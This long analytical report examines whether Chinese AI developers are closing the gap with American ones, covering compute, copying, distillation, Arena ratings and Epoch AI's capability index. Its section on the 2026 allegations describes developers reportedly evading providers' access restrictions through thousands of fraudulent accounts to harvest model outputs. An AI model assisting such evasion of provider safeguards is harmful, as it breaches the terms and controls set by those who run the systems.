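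As a made-up example, suppose each tenfold increase in spending on the new method adds 5 points, and the leader can afford $500 million and the follower $50 million. While both spend $1 million, they are level. Once both spend all they can, the leader is 5 points ahead, even though the follower has understood the method perfectly from the beginning.

Amodei ran a rival company and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reason to play down R1. But in an interview with ChinaTalk he conceded that DeepSeek might now belong among the few companies able to train frontier models, which he called a milestone. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, disputed his estimate that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. According to the reply, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that outperformed V3 at coding was the October 2024 update,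 so the lag was shorter than he claimed. The reply also suggested that Chinese models might soon take the lead.

Some independent evidence supports Amodei on the main point. Epoch AI compared V3 with American base models and estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency. DeepSeek therefore trailed by more in the older, more expensive kind of training than in reasoning, where it was one to four months behind on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI also warns that the rush to develop reasoning models obscures the longer trend between American and Chinese developers, because the method raised efficiency much more than most innovations do.

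Over the next few months, the forecast held for DeepSeek but not for every developer. OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days after R1, scored 1.7 ECI points higher. By the end of May, DeepSeek had updated R1 and gained 2.4 points, but OpenAI had released o3, which put its best model 5 points ahead. Google, with far more chips than DeepSeek, came within a point of o3 in June. A gap that reopens because one company can afford more compute than another is not yet a compounding lead.

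## How followers kept up with less compute

Several developers that stayed within months of the frontier had far less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet in February 2026 MiniMax had one of the 15 best models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, TechInformed reported.

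In its April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch asks whether each helps followers more than leaders, because a new method that halves the compute everybody needs leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

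### Inventing and copying methods

A shortage of compute can make researchers inventive. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. A small developer can also risk trying an untested method, because a failed training run costs it much less than it would cost a company with runs many times larger.

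But the leaders can run more experiments. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea will work in a large model until they try it at some scale, and developers spend most of their compute on such experiments. Some inventions also help developers with the most compute more than they help others. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The leaders also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the leaders' pay is still roughly twice as high after adjusting for local prices.

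Epoch AI concludes that invention probably helps leaders more than followers. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute). Epoch concedes that these ideas may not have needed much compute at the time, so the record shows where they came from more clearly than why they came from those companies.

Copying spares a follower the leader's failed experiments, which could save a lot of compute. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a follower that could skip every experiment could train the same models with a tenth of the compute, which almost exactly matches the followers' disadvantage. No developer seems to come close to skipping every experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

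Followers can sometimes imitate a system without knowing its details. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, well before it published the details. Within seven months, a small academic team used a few general facts about the design to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train, by Epoch AI's rough estimate.

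Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Epoch cites an economic study in which firms benefited only slightly from others' research. A 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2–3%.

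These are good reasons to think a follower will not catch up with the leader by copying. Staying a fixed distance behind is easier. If a follower always needs three months to work out a new method and three more to train a model with it, it will be six months behind on methods no matter how many the leader invents.

### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original technique, the weaker model learns from the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible next token. A rival developer normally sees only the finished text, but training on that also works well.

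DeepSeek tested this when it released R1. It used about 800,000 examples it prepared with R1 to fine-tune several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's size in active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. These are only a small part of R1's total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
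| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is within 10 points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest gets 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, whose problems are harder. It scores 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

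Epoch AI estimates that distillation let models reach a given GPQA score with several times less compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For a given MATH score, it estimates a reduction of at least a hundredfold. This large difference suggests that much of the MATH gain was specific to that kind of problem.

Evidence from broader sets of tasks suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold reduction as the upper limit of distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet Arena voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, a lead of about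 42 points. However, the mini models are worse at recalling facts, and distilled models in general may be better at popular benchmarks than at other work.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation helps followers more than leaders, and that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. For example, if distillation cut the compute a follower needed to a quarter, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 40%.

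Training on another model's outputs takes little text. The 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment, at about 5,000 tokens each, came to about 4 billion tokens. But outputs alone are probably not enough to make a model that reasons well on many kinds of task. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower would still have to pay for.

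### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

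If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times the amount in DeepSeek's Qwen experiment. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion, less than half the amount in that experiment. The collection Anthropic reported could therefore explain much of how MiniMax kept up, but little of how DeepSeek did. Anthropic's figures cover only Claude, though. In the same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security.

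The US government made the same accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign groups, mostly in China, were extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale. He added that the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy had already denied the accusations.

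In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make its new model, Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quoted researchers who objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. If Xian's dates are right, Moonshot could hardly have built K3 mainly from Fable 5's outputs. But two weeks is long enough for some fine-tuning (DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took less than 12 days), and the dates don't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models.

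In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and objected that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million figure left out the cost of distilled data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six responded to requests for comment. Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice, including among American companies.

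Anthropic's figures had meanwhile grown much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Part of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and answered with its replies, so the totals for those two companies may include these requests.

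Anthropic's accusations and Amodei's comments on R1 both come from a rival that favours export controls on chips. Anthropic's counts, even if accurate, measure how much text the companies collected, and nobody has published a measurement of how much their models improved as a result. The agencies' word "core" is a stronger claim than Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving. It also fits poorly with the results of R1-Zero, which came within two points of R1's AIME score through reinforcement learning alone, although its base model was trained on web data that included some OpenAI outputs.

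Kimi K3's weaknesses offer some indirect evidence of distillation. American and British government testers found that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while the leading American models scored 76.2% with their cyber safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced questions about cyberattacks and Claude's outputs would therefore have taught K3 little about them. However, Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distilled models can gain dangerous cyber skills even from exchanges that contain little on the subject. K3 could also be weak in this area because Moonshot did less of its own training in it.

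### Diminishing returns to compute

Followers may also catch up because extra compute buys less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument about a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. They use a published formula that relates loss *L* to training compute *C*, in FLOP:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

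If a leader always has ten times the follower's compute and both scale up at the same speed, the leader's avoidable loss (the part above the floor that no amount of compute can remove) stays 30% lower than the follower's. The absolute difference shrinks, however, as both approach the floor. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by 2.8 a year. Together, these make effective compute grow 14-fold a year, which reduces the difference in loss by about a third annually.

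Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that followers converge on the frontier even when the leader's spending grows much faster than theirs. In their main example, two developers start with $1,000 each. One keeps its budget constant, and the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from better algorithms and from hardware whose computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. By the paper's formula, the difference in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the richer developer has 70 times as much compute. After ten years it has more than 300,000 times as much, but the difference has fallen to 0.09.

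This result depends heavily on assuming that everyone shares the progress in algorithms. If the poorer developer got only the better hardware, the same formula would give a difference of about 0.49 after ten years, more than five times as large. The argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for training on model-generated text, which could teach entirely new skills. In their data, the gap between the best models and the best cheap ones has narrowed, but the gap seems constant or growing when they compare models by number of parameters.

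Models can get closer in loss without getting closer in what they can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that gaps eventually vanish on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. Gaps can last or grow on measures that have no maximum.

Suppose a leader's model fails at 0.5% of the steps in a task and a follower's at 1%. The leader's model then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 138 steps, while the follower's has an even chance at about 69 steps. If both later make a tenth as many errors, the difference in error rates falls from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, but the difference in task length grows from about 69 steps to about 693.

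Diminishing returns can therefore help explain why Chinese and American scores on MMLU almost met near the maximum by the end of 2024, but not a narrowing gap on the ECI. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that an index of this kind rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so a constant tenfold advantage would give a constant gap in points.

With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays about ten and a half months behind. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four, the lag falls to about four months. Both lags are within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese developers. The calculation is very rough because it treats effective compute as the only thing that determines capability, but it suggests that a large compute gap is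 compatible with a short, steady lag.

### What each cause depends on

Followers can distill a leader's models only if the leader releases them. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which were not available to the general public. Followers also can't use a withheld model in their own research. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help build training environments and to study model design, so Alibaba was getting whatever boost Claude gives to AI research. If a leader sold only its older models, followers would get both benefits later.

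Copying depends on researchers and papers moving between developers. It could continue for some time after a leader stopped releasing its best models, because researchers would still change jobs. Gundlach and colleagues' argument from diminishing returns assumes shared progress in algorithms, which also depends on this movement, so even that argument would weaken if developers became much more secretive.

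Followers' own inventions, cheaper hardware and growing budgets do not depend on what leaders release or on their methods spreading, and neither would the theft of a model's parameters. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. It does not expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres on a huge scale while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Chinese companies can rent or smuggle some chips, and may later be able to buy better domestic ones. If followers' compute grew at the leaders' pace but they could not distil the leaders' models, the rough calculation puts them ten and a half months behind. If the leaders' methods also stopped spreading, followers would have to match the leaders'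 inventions with their own to stay even that close.

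## Near-parity on the Arena leaderboard, 2025 to 2026

The finding people cite most often for convergence comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which said in April 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", mainly on the evidence of the Arena leaderboard. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Rogelberg compared this gap of 39 points, or 2.7%, with one of more than 300 points in May 2023.

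Almost all of that narrowing happened before March 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the gap in February 2025 was 5 points, with OpenAI's o1 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400. The American lead then grew by 34 points by March 2026, although the two countries traded first place several times in between. The 5-point figure is uncertain, because the 2025 AI Index put the February 2025 gap at 23 points. The 2026 edition uses ratings that Arena has adjusted for the style of the answers, which probably explains most of the difference. By either figure, the gap was wider in March 2026 than in February 2025.

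### From votes to ratings

Arena's visitors see two anonymous answers and can vote for either one, "tie" or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024 and found that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose strength changes, but a language model normally stays the same after release. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that reversing the order of the votes changed the ratings substantially. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, announced a replacement in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The new method, the Bradley–Terry model, uses all the votes at once to find the strengths of the language models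 that make those votes most probable. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, then multiplies each strength by 400 and adds 1,000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this rescaling "purely cosmetic" because it only puts the ratings in the same range as those of chess players.

The formula for expected votes is the same as before, so a leader 39 points ahead should get 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or 55.6%, of the votes, counting each tie as half a vote. If a third of votes were ties, voters would choose Claude 39% of the time and Dola-Seed 28% of the time.

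The 2.7% has no such meaning, because the 1,000 points that Arena adds to each rating are arbitrary. If Arena added nothing, the two models would have 503 and 464 points, and Claude would lead by 8.4%. If it added 10,000, the lead would be 0.4%. Voters would prefer Claude equally often in every case. The percentage also falls as ratings rise, since a 39-point lead is 3.9% over a rival with 1,000 points but 2% over a rival with 2,000. Top ratings have risen from one generation of models to the next, so a constant lead in points would look like slow convergence when expressed as a percentage.

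Ratings from different tables can't be safely compared either. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had 1,201 points in LMSYS's December 2023 table, but OpenAI's best model of early 2023, the same GPT-4, has 1,322 in Stanford HAI's data. The other models and the method of calculation had changed between the two.

Here are the main gaps in the AI Index 2026, converted from points into votes.

| Gap | Date | Points | Leader's expected share of votes |
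|---|---|---|---|
| United States to China | February 2025 | 5 | 50.7% |
| United States to China | March 2026 | 39 | 55.6% |
| Closed to open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 73.1% |
| Closed to open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 51.0% |
| Closed to open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 57.0% |
| First to fourth developer | Previous AI Index | 97 | 63.6% |
| First to fourth developer | March 2026 | 22 | 53.2% |

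Small gaps can also arise by chance. A model's rating has a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 7 points after 10,000. Arena therefore publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly have, and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap. The 39-point gap probably reflects a real difference, but the two models separated by 5 points in February 2025 may well have been tied.

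### Four developers within 25 points

Many summaries of the AI Index, including the United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, go further and put six developers, two of them Chinese, within 25 points of one another. This cannot be right if the best Chinese model was 39 points behind.

The chapter itself counts four companies within 25 points, all American: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) were 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic. The mistake probably comes from the chapter's list of highlights, where a heading refers to four companies within 25 points but the text below it names all six as "top tier". That text does not mention ByteDance, which had the best Chinese model.

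The gap between closed and open-weight models widened during the same period. In August 2024 the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1-405B, was 7 points behind the best closed model. By March 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was 49 points behind the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6. Stanford HAI attributes the change to new closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best Chinese model was also no longer open-weight by March 2026, and it was 10 points ahead of GLM-5.

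The gap's sevenfold growth in 19 months is weak evidence of compounding, because the initial 7 points was close to the margin of error and almost any later gap would be a large multiple of it. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, in which closed developers gained a one-time lead by introducing reasoning models and open-weight developers only partly closed it.

### What a chat vote can detect

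Arena describes its main leaderboard as a ranking of models for everyday chat. Two models may answer most everyday questions about equally well and still differ greatly on hard ones. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that only 5.5% of the questions count as expert-level. Suppose one model gets 90% of the votes on those questions and half on the rest. It would get 52.2% of the votes overall, a lead of about 15 points, but its lead on the expert questions alone would be 382 points.

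Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026 suggests that this is a real problem (Arena, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which had just come first on Artificial Analysis's index, had 1,502 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier, had 1,503. If nine months of progress at a leading developer hardly affects the votes, a small gap between an American and a Chinese model is weak evidence that they are equally capable. The top ten models all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, so the best Chinese model was at least 26 points behind the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 1,527.

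Developers can also tune their models to Arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only selected scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high. Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the version the developer releases. Since September 2025 it has marked such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the effect of luck, but the developer can still choose the version that Arena's voters like best.

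These practices have probably exaggerated the American lead. According to Willison's summary of the paper, Arena showed models from Google and OpenAI in many more contests than other models, which gave those companies more data on what voters like. Arena had also silently retired 205 of its 243 public models. The removals affected open-weight models most, and Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights. The 39-point gap may therefore overstate the American lead in pleasing Arena's voters, though it may also understate the lead on difficult work. Measuring the lead in months, or using tests with private questions, avoids some of these problems.

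### Two kinds of convergence

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for convergence in Arena's records of 422 models from 59 organisations from March 2024 to September 2026. They used separate ratings for eight categories: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer questions, conversations with several turns, and English.

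Their results involve two kinds of convergence that economists distinguish when studying whether poor countries are catching up with rich ones. Beta convergence means those who are behind improve faster, while sigma convergence means the spread between everyone shrinks. Beta convergence does not guarantee sigma convergence, because new successes and failures can keep pushing competitors apart. Suppose every developer closes 48% of its distance from the average with each release, but luck also moves its rating up or down by a typical 40 points. A group that starts with a typical spread of 20 points will eventually spread out to about 47, even though the laggards are always catching up.

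The Arena scores are evidence for sigma convergence. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. These gaps are differences in points, so the scale's arbitrary zero does not affect them. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4, so the crowding is not only due to the same companies releasing more models.

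To measure beta convergence, Raman and colleagues looked at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its highest-rated model. For each category, they compared the new model's improvement over the old one with the old one's gap to the best rival:

improvement = developer's usual gain in the category + everyone's usual gain in that category and quarter + *β* × gap + error

They estimated *β* at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. So when a developer was 10 points further behind than usual, its next model gained about 4.8 points more than usual. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

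The coefficient measures how quickly developers return to their usual positions, which can be permanently far apart. Economists call this conditional convergence. A developer that always trails the leader by 100 points would not affect the estimate, because the first two terms account for it. Conditional convergence would be compatible with a stable hierarchy of developers, but not with gaps that grow in proportion to their own size.

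When Raman and colleagues compared categories within the same release, the coefficient rose to 0.95. If a developer's model was unusually weak at mathematics relative to its other skills, the next model made up nearly all of that weakness. Much of the catch-up in the main estimate may therefore come from developers fixing their models' weakest skills.

If followers catch up through diffusion, learning mainly from the leader, they should improve more in a category after the leader has moved ahead in it. Raman and colleagues tested the old model's rating and the best rival's rating separately. A developer's own weakness in a category predicted improvement there, but they found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger new model (coefficient −0.08, standard error 0.12). The test is not precise enough to exclude a modest effect, and it would miss any copying of methods that improve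 every category at once.

### Regression to the mean

Chance could make larger gaps go with larger improvements, producing a positive coefficient, even if developers were not responding to the gaps at all. If unlucky votes put the old model's rating 10 points too low, its gap to the best rival and the new model's improvement over it both look 10 points too large.

Raman and colleagues used Arena's own error estimates to subtract this effect, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also measured the effect directly by randomly splitting 116,257 individual votes from April to July 2025 into two halves and calculating every model's rating separately from each half. Both halves cover the same models, so any difference between a model's two ratings is due to chance. Treating these differences as improvements gave a coefficient of about 0.10, far less than 0.48. The votes covered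 only three of the eight categories, so this check indicates the likely size of the effect but does not replace the main estimate.

The regression would be biased even without errors in the votes, because it has to estimate each developer's normal position from few observations. The 12 developers replaced their best model about nine times each. If a developer's rating relative to its rivals drifted at random, it would still seem to return to its average, because the average includes the later values. With nine releases per developer, a simple regression of this kind gives a coefficient of about 0.3 when there is no catch-up. The true rate of catch-up could therefore be well below 0.48.

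The same bias makes it hard to say whether catch-up is speeding up. Raman and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.46 for 2025 and 0.85 for 2026. But there were only 41 replacements in 2026, compared with 60 in 2025, and the bias grows as the number of releases per developer falls. A real increase would be surprising if automated research were already helping leaders pull away.

### Why their model converges

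The paper also includes a mathematical model of the competition, in which each developer divides its investment among several capabilities to win as many comparisons as possible. A "production function" turns each developer's total investment so far into capability. Raman and colleagues prove that competition leads to convergence under certain conditions, mainly about diminishing returns.

One condition is that a developer that is behind must still have room to improve. Let *m* be the least that one more unit of investment could add to a capability, whichever way the developer spent it. The condition is

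*m*² ≥ *μ* × gap

where *μ* is a positive constant. A developer that is four times as far behind must therefore get at least twice the minimum benefit from extra investment. Together with some technical assumptions, this guarantees that a trailing developer improves in each round by at least a fraction *β* of its gap, where

*β* = *pμ* / (*M* + *pμ*)

Here *p* is the minimum value that competition gives to an improvement, and *M* is a limit on how steeply the cost of extra investment rises. If *pμ* equals *M*, for instance, the developer improves by at least half its gap.

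Catching up at this rate is not enough to eliminate the gap, because the leader is also improving. If *β* is 0.5 and the leader gains 50 points in every round, a follower 100 points behind can also gain 50 points each round and never get any closer. The proof therefore also requires that the benefit of extra investment eventually falls to zero for every developer, so that the leader slows down and the gap shrinks.

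This assumption rules out a compounding lead, because a developer's capability in the model depends only on its own investment, and better AI never makes its research more productive. If it did, the benefit of further investment could rise as the leader advanced, and the proof would no longer apply. The model shows how diminishing returns could have produced the close scores on Arena, but it doesn't show that returns will keep diminishing once AI does much of the research.

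Raman and colleagues write that their data do not show that leaderboard competition causes convergence, since competition and model development influence each other. They also say they cannot identify the mechanism behind the catch-up. Diminishing returns are one possible mechanism, but copying, distillation and larger budgets could produce similar ratings.

Raman and colleagues also have some evidence on where users go, which matters for the user data and revenue loops. They looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, and calculated the "effective number" of AI developers on it. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the developers' shares of usage. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and three have 10% each, they count as only 1.9. The effective number grew by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025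 and August 2026, so usage on OpenRouter was spreading out, when a strong user loop should have concentrated it. However, the service handles only a small part of all AI use, and its customers may switch between models more readily than most people do.

### Who is left in the comparison

Both kinds of convergence can appear just because of which developers and models are counted. The gap to the 50th-ranked model depends partly on how many models there are. LMSYS had tested a little over 45 models by December 2023, and Arena listed 427 in November 2026. The 50th-ranked model is average in a list of 100 but in the top eighth of a list of 400. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread throughout, going from 100 models to 400 narrows the gap between the first and the 50th by more than a quarter. That is less than half the 66% narrowing that Raman and colleagues found, so the longer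 list probably explains only part of the crowding.

Selection is a more serious problem for the catch-up coefficient. Raman and colleagues included only developers that had replaced their best model at least four times, which left 12 of the 59 organisations. A company that fell behind and gave up would not have qualified. Suppose ten developers start 100 points behind the leader. Five catch up, and the other five fall 200 points behind and stop releasing models. The average gap is still 100 points, but a study of the survivors would find perfect convergence. Economists comparing growth across countries have had the same problem. A sample of countries that are rich today will show convergence, because it leaves out those that started poor and stayed poor.

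The headline about four developers within 25 points has this weakness too, because the four are whichever companies were closest to the top. In August 2024 Meta was 7 points behind the top model. By March 2026 its best model had only 1,335 points, 168 behind Anthropic's, a gap at which voters would prefer Claude about 72% of the time. Stanford HAI attributed this to a slowdown in Meta's releases. Meta was not among the four closest developers, so its fall had no effect on the 25-point figure. Meta then recovered, and in November 2026 its Muse Wonder had 1,512 points, ahead of every Anthropic model and 15 points behind Google's best. Few companies could afford such a recovery, but Meta made it in eight months, from a gap more than four times as large as the one between the United States and China.

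## The lag in months: Epoch AI and the US government's tests

Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, measure the gap in months, using tasks with checkable results rather than Arena's votes on which answers people prefer. Both find that American developers have stayed ahead of Chinese ones, but their estimates of followers' lag range from about three to eight months. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests and the rules for counting.

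### One scale from many tests

The ECI links 41 benchmarks of very different difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Many models have taken several of these benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare their difficulty. If the same models score about 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder. The ECI can therefore place a new model that has taken only harder benchmarks on the same scale as an old one that took only easier benchmarks.

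Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model with capability *C* should score, on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ECI, and a model whose ECI equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for telling apart two models near that difficulty, but worse when both are far above or below it.

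Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates, training compute or nationality. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts all benchmarks on a common range. The method also produces a range of plausible values, typically several points wide, for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which fix the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, also proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in progress, such as those that automated AI research might cause.

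Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a single ECI score means nothing by itself, but that equal differences should represent equal gains in capability anywhere on the scale. Scores shift a little whenever new results arrive, even for models that nobody has retested. The index includes some developer-reported scores, but Epoch AI also runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of developers publishing only their best numbers. Epoch AI has no comparable remedy when a developer tunes a model for the benchmarks.

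### Lags on the ECI

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from an American developer. Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These figures cover three years and leave out 2026, because the newest model in Epoch AI's data dates from 17 December 2025. As of that date, no Chinese model had scored higher than OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

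The lag measured for a single model depends on the counting rule. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, and it scores 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.0 on 25 March. The difference is less than a point, so the two models match under the one-point rule, and the lag is 251 days, or 8.2 months. If the American model must score at least as high as V3.2, the first to qualify are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both from 16 April, and the lag is 7.5 months.

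China already had a better model than V3.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached 145.3 on 25 July, four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which equals the shortest lag in Epoch's range. China's best score then rose by only 0.02 points by the end of the year. Over the same months the American frontier rose from 148.8 to 154.0, so the score gap grew from 3.5 points to 8.7, and the time since Gemini 2.5 Pro grew from four months to nine. Measured over this period alone, the American lead would appear to be growing quickly.

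Later data make the second half of 2025 look less dramatic. When Epoch AI recalculated the index in 2026, V3.2 rose to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3, less than a point apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, then scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag can reasonably be counted as about eight months, from the release of GPT-5, which it had passed, or as five months, from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not.

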